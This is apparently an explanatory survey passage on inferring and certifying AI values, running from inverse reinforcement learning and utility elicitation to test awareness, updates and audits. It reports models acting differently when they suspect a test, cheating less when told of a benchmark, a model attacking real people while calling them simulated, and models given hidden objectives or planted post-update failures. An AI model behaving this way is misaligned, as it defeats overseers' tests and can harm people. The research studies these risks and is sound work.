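Some departures from rationality make an agent's rewards easier to identify. Cao and colleagues assume that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ is a known noise level and Q includes a small bonus for varying its actions. They prove that a policy π fits exactly the reward functions

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

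where v can be any function of the states. Choosing v amounts to deciding how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, for a model of choice used in economics, that this is essentially the only ambiguity.

Suppose a robot at a junction can stop, for a reward of 0, or enter a room that gives a single reward one step later. With λ = 1, the log-odds of entering are the immediate reward for entering plus γ times the later reward. Three agents with different rewards are each as likely to enter as to stop when γ = 0.9, but their probabilities of entering differ under a second discount factor.

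| Reward for entering | Reward one step later | Enters when γ = 0.9 | Enters when γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 2 | 50% | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.8 | −2 | 50% | 69% |

Rolland and colleagues show in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how to calculate whether two environments or discount factors differ enough to identify the rewards. With n states there are 2n unknown values, n for each environment, and each state-action pair gives one linear equation. The rewards are determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1. With nine cells as the states and four actions, there are 36 equations in 18 unknowns, and the matrix must have rank 17.

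No number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A bonus for sunny days raises the value of every action equally, so it never affects the agent's choices. It would matter only in an environment where the agent could influence the weather, just as the vase weight matters only in environments with vases.

Two nearly identical environments may satisfy the rank condition and still be of little practical use. At the junction, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 reduces the first agent's chance of entering from 50 to 49.5 per cent. An observer would need to watch about 27,000 choices at the lower value for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the agent enter less than half the time. Cao and colleagues note that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the observed frequencies do not cause large errors in the solution.

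A second environment can also show that the model is wrong. In the example with nine cells, 17 of the 36 equations determine the unknowns, and the other 19 must be consistent with that solution. If any are not, no reward function fits, so the agent does not choose as the model assumes.

However, this check cannot rule out the perverse or indifferent explanations. A noisy agent that favours its worst options behaves exactly like a noisy rational agent with the opposite rewards. An agent that goes left 70 per cent of the time out of habit, wherever left leads, also fits the model perfectly in every environment, with rewards of ln 0.7 for going left and ln 0.3 for going right. The method would output a preference for going left, although the agent may have none. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point that if the agent does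 not choose as the model assumes, the fitted reward function is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Even when an agent does choose noisily, the observer may have some of the details wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse how far such errors can distort the inferred reward function. They measure the distortion with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

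An error in the noise level is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown. But if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference.

Suppose an agent at the junction has γ = 0.9 and gets a reward of −0.8 for entering and 2 one step later. Its log-odds of entering are −0.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 1, so it enters 73 per cent of the time. An observer who thinks γ is 0.89 may infer rewards of 891 for entering and −1,000 one step later. These fit the observed choices perfectly, because 891 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 1. But with the correct discount factor, the log-odds are 891 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −9, so a robot trained on the inferred rewards would almost never enter. An error of 0.001 in γ can have the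 same effect if the inferred rewards are ten times as large. In practice the error may be much larger, since published estimates of how people discount the future differ widely.

Mistakes about where actions lead are just as serious. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a gridworld is slippery, so a robot that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both, and if the rewards for moving left are the opposites, no choice in the slippery world distinguishes the two functions. If the robot instead always moves straight, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

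Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed policy. Under noisy choice, two reward functions that are near zero and exact opposites produce almost the same behaviour, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred reward function. Excluding small reward functions does not help, because one can always make them large by adding a component that has no effect on choices.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee, even if most pairs cause no problem. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may help. If the observer at the junction knew that every reward was between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in γ could shift the comparison by at most 0.1. The error could then mislead the observer only about agents that enter between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent of the time. But the restriction helps only if the agent's true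 reward function satisfies it, and the observer cannot establish that from the agent's choices at the junction.

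## Asking a language model what it values

The gridworld guarantees depend on three things that a language model lacks: a reward function that a tester can read, an agreed list of features, and a known rule that turns rewards into choices. Researchers who want to test a model's values have to supply substitutes for all three.

One approach treats short descriptions of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", as states and assigns each one a number, its utility. This approach needs no features, but without them, nothing can be inferred about a new description from the utilities of 500 others. Another approach uses the numbers that a network computes when it processes a text as features. Both approaches assume that choices are noisy rather than rational.

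A utility function that fits a model's answers may still fail to predict what the model does in other tasks. Even if the function predicts behaviour, the model may not pursue it by finding new ways to reach high-utility outcomes when the usual ones are blocked. As with other agents that may be irrational, behaviour alone cannot establish whether the model does this. So far there is good evidence that utility functions fit models' answers, mixed evidence that they predict behaviour in other tasks, and very little evidence that models pursue them.

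### Utilities for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single utility function can account for a language model's choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from small gifts to an asteroid striking Earth, and had 23 models, including GPT-4o, choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes, which gave them a probability for each choice.

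They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ with variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the language model should pick the better one 84 per cent of the time.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. To avoid asking about all of them, a program started with a random selection and kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had seldom been compared. Mazeika and colleagues do not give the total number of comparisons. In a separate experiment with 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 pairs, they used 12,746 questions.

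A tester with a reference ranking of the 500 outcomes could confirm it with 499 comparisons if the language model made no errors. But these comparisons are between neighbours in the ranking, where noise is most likely to reverse the answer. Suppose the mean utilities are evenly spaced from −3 to 3 and each utility has a variance of 1. The model would pick the better of two neighbours only 50.3 per cent of the time. The tester would have to ask about each pair about 59,000 times for the majority answer to be right with 95 per cent probability. In practice, then, the tester can check only the broad order.

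The fit was better for language models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. More capable models also gave a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results.

This is good evidence that a utility function fits the answers, but many of the outcomes have an obvious order. A model that has learned what people generally consider good will rank a fall in global poverty above getting a kayak, and getting a kayak above an asteroid strike. Its preferences among those three will almost never form a cycle, whether or not it pursues any of them.

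Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple functions that predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the models' answers. The activations therefore contain information about the ranking. To show that the model uses this information when it acts, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

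### A missing neutral option

The most disputed results are the exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. From GPT-4o's answers, they calculated a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. Such rates are sensitive to small differences in utility. If a is 0.2 for both countries, a difference of 0.46 in b produces a rate of ten to one.

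In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries in pairs, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that the apparent hierarchy is due in large part to the format of the question.

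The neutral answers could reflect indifference, or they could be a stock response GPT-4o learned in training. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Tie-breaking alone can't explain a rate of ten to one, because a model that cared only about numbers and used nationality to break ties would always save the larger group. However, Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their experiment does not show whether the rates would still appear if the model had a neutral option.

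Khan and colleagues found other effects of format in five models. With 180 survey questions, they reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries. In a simulated hiring task, they asked the models to rate cover letters rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly for three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach. Khan and colleagues allow that preferences may still be stable in particular settings.

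Mazeika and colleagues had run their own robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The utilities hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the question. But all these variants kept the forced choice between two outcomes. The two sets of results are compatible if a model's ranking is stable within a format but changes from one format to another.

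Mazeika and colleagues also propose an explanation for the effects of option order. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" indicates indifference in a forced choice. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into 50–50 splits, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

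*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that position bias is concentrated where two options are close in utility. It also shows that the fitted function can depend on wording. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, one fitted parameter fell from 0.31 to 0.19 when the researchers presented the options in neutral sentences instead of the baseline prompt. The fitted function explained about 90 per cent of the variation in both cases, so a tester who used only one wording could not have told from the fit that another wording gives a different function.

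### From answers to other tasks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict a model's answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These questions are still about what the model prefers, although its answers are no longer limited to "A" or "B".

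Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, used tasks less similar to the original questions. They had five frontier models compare all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, then checked whether the resulting ranking predicted the models' behavior in separate conversations. It predicted which recipients the models would recommend to a user, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

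The ranking hardly predicted how well the models performed. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear effect. For one of the two that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

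Recommending a donation is close to stating a preference, so the high correlations show only limited transfer. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations from the training data. They did not test for planning, concealment or resistance to correction, which would be better evidence that a model pursues its ranking.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether preferred outcomes can motivate a model. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the same experiment, these models also valued people's lives differently depending on their nationality and religion.

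Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. They took this outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of language models judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome went with which text. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other changes to the prompt.

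| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort improved the work, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. The 95 per cent interval for high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect must be small. Harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, but the researchers chose them without using the fitted rankings, and developers had probably trained models to avoid such causes. These results count against using fitted utilities to predict effort. They are weaker evidence about decisions in which the outcome itself is at stake, and an assistant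 may work equally hard for causes it ranks low because that is its job.

Other tests also give mixed results. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation did depend on the recipient. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict the models' choices in strategic games. In every game, all the models chose actions that earned them more than the fitted preferences predicted. The prediction covered only the final round, when planning ahead doesn't matter, so wrong assumptions about how far ahead the models plan cannot explain the gap.

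### Asking for the weights directly

The least demanding test of a rational agent in a gridworld is a single weight query. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did something similar in medicine. They gave language models patient cases and asked for the probability of an illness. Separately, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers they estimated the relative weights the models' decisions gave to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

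Suppose a false diagnosis costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is 30 per cent, the expected cost is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60 per cent, the expected cost of a diagnosis falls to 0.4, which makes it the best choice. As with the weights in a gridworld, only the ratios between the costs matter.

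Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their costs. The stated costs matched between 24 and 60 per cent of the models' decisions, while the estimated costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent. A tester who relied on the stated costs would therefore often mispredict a model's decisions. The estimated costs matched more decisions partly because the researchers estimated them from those same decisions, and partly because some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to match.

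The estimated costs also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added the correct probability of illness, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The researchers had predicted how much the decisions would improve if the costs stayed the same, but these predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation was 0.56 when the prompt specified a cost function. The method can therefore describe decisions under one prompt without reliably predicting them under another. Yamin and colleagues say that it describes behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it.

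### The Alignment Auditor

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a model's ordinary outputs instead of asking the model about its preferences. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on models whose training objective they knew. They trained Pythia, SmolLM and Llama models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to set the reward. The original and trained versions of each model then continued the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000 text openings, with each continuation about 20 tokens long. The auditing program had to infer the reward from these pairs of continuations.

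The program assumes that the reward of a continuation o is a weighted sum,

R(o) = θ·φ(o),

where φ(o) is an average of the language model's internal representations of the text. These features stay fixed while the program estimates the weights θ. It treats the trained version's continuation as the preferred one and uses the same noisy-choice formula as the driving simulator. It starts with a normal distribution over the weights and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs.

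For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the inferred reward favoured the trained version's continuation in 77.3 per cent of pairs. It gave a randomly chosen harmless text a higher reward than a randomly chosen toxic one about 92 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, with data on helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked 72.9 per cent of pairs correctly. The rewards fit reasonably well, but if an objective depends on something that a weighted sum of the chosen features cannot express, more pairs will not reveal it. The formula also ignores the prompt, so a sentence gets the same reward whether it is a kind reply or a cruel one.

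Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For Llama 3.2 1B, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. With 2,048 features, this means the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 per cent. Pairwise accuracy stayed about the same, at 76.0 and 75.2 per cent. More data usually narrows the distribution even when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features, so a narrower distribution does not show that the assumptions are right.

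The researchers also tested whether the inferred reward is more uncertain for unfamiliar texts. Its variance had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula. Because the program treats the weights as independent, the variance is the sum of σᵢ²φᵢ² over the features, which generally grows as a text's features move away from their average. The variance is still useful for detecting odd inputs. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, it distinguished the affected outputs from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6.

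Finally, Bou and colleagues retrained the original model using the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which scored well but made no sense. With rewards from later rounds, its text stayed coherent, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original classifier. This test is closer than a measure of fit to the definition of alignment used in the gridworlds, because it checks whether a policy trained on the inferred reward also scores well on the true one. However, it checks average behaviour on a set of prompts, not the loss in every state.

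The retraining test shows that the inferred reward can produce similar behaviour in another copy of the model, but the audited model may be pursuing a different reward, because different objectives can lead to the same behaviour on these prompts. In a real audit, the tester might also lack the original version of the model and the true reward for comparison. The tester could still notice fragments like those from the first round, but might miss the problem in a fluent model trained on the wrong objective.

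## What finite testing leaves open about a language model

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A tester who tried a trillion prompts every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to try them all. If the model could fail on any single prompt, no shorter test can prove that it never fails, just as only a full set of answers could prove the rule "always right".

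Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving them out makes exhaustive testing feasible only for short prompts. Suppose only 100 tokens make sense at each position. The same tester could test the remaining 10²⁰ prompts of ten tokens in about three years, but prompts of 20 tokens would take 3 × 10²⁰ years. The tester would also have to assume that nobody will ever send the model gibberish, or that doing so would be harmless.

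A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that if such a test must cover all texts up to a certain length and never pass a faulty model, the number of queries it needs in the worst case is proportional to the number of those texts.

This rules out a certificate for all prompts if the tester assumes nothing about the model, but certificates for narrower sets of inputs may still be possible. Suppose a clinic lets a model read only a form with six questions, each with ten possible answers. The form can be filled in a million ways, and the tester can certify the model by trying them all, provided the model always gives the same response to the same completed form. With ten more questions there are 10¹⁶ ways, too many to try, so the tester again needs to know something about how the model's response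 depends on the form.

### Comparing a model with a reference

A tester can bound a language model's average failure rate without considering how many prompts are possible. If the model answers 3,000 randomly drawn prompts without a failure, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however long the prompts are. Prompt length starts to matter when the tester wants to know more than the average.

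Agarwal and colleagues consider a tester who has a complete reference, a distribution Q that gives the correct probability of every text. The tester can draw texts from the model, whose own distribution P is unknown, and wants to know whether P is close to Q. The distance is the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all texts x. Their test first chooses a length that Q rarely exceeds and fails the model if it exceeds that length too often. It then compares how often the model produces each of the k texts up to that length. For a tolerance of ε and a probability of error of at most δ, the number of samples is proportional to

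√k/ε² + (k/log k) · log(1/δ).

The paper's conclusion has k log k, but the theorem and its proof have the smaller term, k/log k. The number of samples grows exponentially with the length of the text because k does. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 and leaves out the constant factor, which the paper does not give.

| Vocabulary | Longest text, in tokens | Possible texts | Samples, up to a constant factor |
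|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 8,421 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.4 million | 850,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ |

This test is practical for a robot that issues three commands from a list of 20, but not for a chatbot. Even the smaller of the two terms is 10²⁷ in the last row.

The theorem as worded is too strong. It requires the test to accept every model closer to Q than ε and reject every model farther away, but no finite sample can separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it. The method that Agarwal and colleagues use for the k shorter texts only separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε. Adding a similar gap between the theorem's acceptance and rejection thresholds would fix it without changing how the number of samples grows with k.

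Matching a reference distribution is also an odd way to certify alignment. A model that gives all the right answers in different words would fail. A model at a distance of 0.1 would pass a test with that tolerance, although the reference could never produce 5 per cent of its texts. The bound makes this very demanding kind of certificate impractical for long texts, but it does not apply to certificates for average failure rates.

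### When behaviour may depend on signs of a test

The 3/n rule assumes that the model acts the same way in a test as in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what a tester can conclude without this assumption. Let h be the conversation so far, and let z be anything the model can observe that is related to whether it is in a test, such as the style of the prompts. The model's policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability of each reply a. The theorem has three assumptions:

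- The tester observes the model only in a finite set of conversations.
- The model's replies may depend on z.
- At least two of the policies the model might have agree in all the tested conversations and differ in others.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to those conversations can distinguish the two policies. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies, averaged over z. In these conversations, both policies give each reply with the same probability, so each record has the same probability under both. Running the same test for longer therefore does not help. Good behaviour in the test shows only that the model has one of the policies that behave well there.

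The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the proof would work without z. Limited coverage is enough to satisfy that assumption, as with the agent that broke vases in a gridworld because the tester had overlooked them. The signs of a test matter because they make the third assumption plausible even when the tester has covered the right topics. A user may later type a test question word for word and get a different answer.

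Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a robot that has to get past deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One robot avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third minimizes steps and takes a risky shortcut wherever it detects few guardrails. All three pass the test. The theorem covers both the second robot's error and the third's strategy, since both robots leave the same test record as the safe one.

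Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would expose both faulty robots. But in practice, the tester may not know which sign the model responds to, or may be unable to remove it.

The theorem also concerns identifying a single policy, which is more than certification requires. Two policies that differ outside the test may both be aligned, just as many reward functions all send a robot to the workshop. The certificate fails only if any policy that remains possible is misaligned. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than a universal impossibility. It rules out a black-box certificate for untested conversations when the tester cannot exclude misaligned policies that behave well in the test. Certificates for the tested conditions remain possible, as do certificates that cover untested conditions for agents of a known kind, such as a rational agent with known features.

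A second result in the paper limits how far behaviour in use can depart from behaviour in a test. Let V be the largest possible difference between the two in the probability of any reply or group of replies. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I),

where I is the mutual information between z and the situation, a measure of how much z reveals about whether the model is in a test. Suppose tests and real uses are equally common, and the best possible guess from z is right 60 per cent of the time. Then I is 0.02 (in natural units) and V is at most 0.2. A harmful reply that has no chance of appearing in tests could appear in up to 20 per cent of real uses. To bring this limit down to 1 per cent, the tester would have to make the tests so realistic that the best guess was right only 50.5 per cent of the time.

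Realistic tests can in principle restore the guarantee, but the tester has to show that the model cannot distinguish them from real use. A capable model may detect signs the tester has not thought of.

### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

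Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because its measure is narrower. In an automated audit, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the awareness to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema finds the description of the measure confusing, and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

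Reading a model's written reasoning would miss some of this awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rate of such awareness in Mythos 5, an earlier model, as "significant, and not always verbalized".

These figures are not enough to calculate the limit on V, because they don't show how often the models raise the possibility of a test in ordinary use. If a model did so in 96 per cent of tests and 96 per cent of real conversations, its suspicion would not help distinguish the two. If the rate in real conversations were 50 per cent instead, and the model's behaviour depended on no other sign of a test, V could be as high as 0.46.

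In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. With the line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative". If the result holds up, a tester who told Fable 5.2 about the test would see only about a fifth of its cheating. The 34 per cent may also be too low, since the model may have suspected a test without being told.

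A model's suspicion that it is being tested casts more doubt on a pass than on a fail. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

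### After the next update

Developers often train a model further after testing it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no black-box test can certify that a model will stay aligned after even one such update, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden answers. The update is one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on some data.

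The result follows because a network can store the same function in many different ways. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b returns every input unchanged when a = b = 1. It does the same when a = 10 and b = 0.1, so no query can distinguish the two versions. Suppose both are then trained on one example, with an input of 1 and a target of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The error is −0.1 for both, and the step adds 0.01b to a and 0.01a to b.

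| | Weights before | Output for an input of 1 | Weights after | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Version 2 | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

After an update on the same harmless example, one version has barely changed and the other has doubled its output. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the same can happen in larger networks for any list of forbidden answers and any update data. The number of forbidden answers that one update can bring out may grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

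They also produced language models that passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and refusal of harmful requests, then failed them after one update on harmless data. These models show that the problem can occur in practice, but not how often it occurs by accident, because the researchers built them to have it.

The theorem rules out any black-box certificate meant to remain valid after an update, but it does not rule out certificates for the present model alone. Bakman and colleagues point out that a tester can check the present model against the list of forbidden answers, although a long list again requires a large number of queries. The practical remedy is to test every new version. A developer who updates a model weekly and wants to keep its failure rate below 0.1 per cent needs 3,000 clean answers for each version, or 156,000 a year. This remedy does not work for a model that keeps learning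 while people use it, because such a model has no finished version to test.

### What computability theory rules out

The results so far assume that the tester sees only the model's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, derives limits that apply even to a tester who can read the system's complete program. The derivation starts from Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is safe.

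To see why, suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever send a forbidden message. Given a program H that sends no messages, we could write a new program that runs H and then sends the forbidden message if H finishes. The new program is safe exactly when H runs forever, so the checker could tell us whether H will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for programs in general.

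Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finiteness of real computers helps a tester with only one system at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every safety rule, whether it holds in all finite configurations. The paper also treats self-modification as a function that turns one program into the next. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change, because this too is a question about the behaviour of programs in general.

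These results rule out only universal certificates. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a tester can check one fixed finite system, though the check may be infeasible. A language model with fixed weights and a limit on prompt length is such a system, since it computes each token in a known number of steps. The obstacle is then the number of prompts, 10⁵⁰. If the model can write and run programs and store notes without limit, it comes closer to the general case.

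Rice's theorem also concerns a checker that classifies every program correctly, whereas a safety test can fail some aligned agents as long as it passes no misaligned ones. For example, a checker that passes only programs with no instruction for sending messages will fail many harmless programs, but it will never pass one that sends a forbidden message.

The same applies to systems that modify themselves. A system could keep changing without losing its certificate if it accepted only changes proven to preserve the safety property, though it would have to reject some safe changes for lack of a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

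Checking one system can still be very hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys results on this difficulty. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of neural network. For one simplified type of transformer, the design behind most language models, verification can require memory that grows exponentially with problem size. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify.

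### What structure and internal access can restore

Some guarantees don't depend on the model. If a payment program refuses every transfer above £100, an assistant that can pay only through that program cannot send £1,000 in one transfer, whatever text the model produces. The tester has to verify a short conventional program instead of a network with billions of weights. Verifying the program confirms the transfer limit but not the model's values, so the assistant may still send £100 to the wrong person.

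Agarwal and colleagues try to simplify the model's own structure. They show how to approximate a single-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. Algorithms for checking the properties of such machines already exist. But the conversion uses a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. For texts of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would have about 10¹⁰⁰ entries. They have not yet tried the method on a real language model, and suggest looking for ways to avoid building the whole table.

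Access to a model's weights removes one of the obstacles. A tester who can read the weights 10 and 0.1 in the tiny network can work out what the next update will do. With a language model, the tester can apply a planned update to a copy and test the copy, but this covers only the updates the tester tries.

Examining the weights might also help distinguish two policies that behave alike in every test, since a model that acts differently outside tests must have something inside it that responds to the signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro regards this as an open problem, because a tester who finds a promising internal feature still has to show that it reflects alignment and not a superficial habit.

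Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested internal access in a blind experiment. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing the objective or the training method. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not find the objective.

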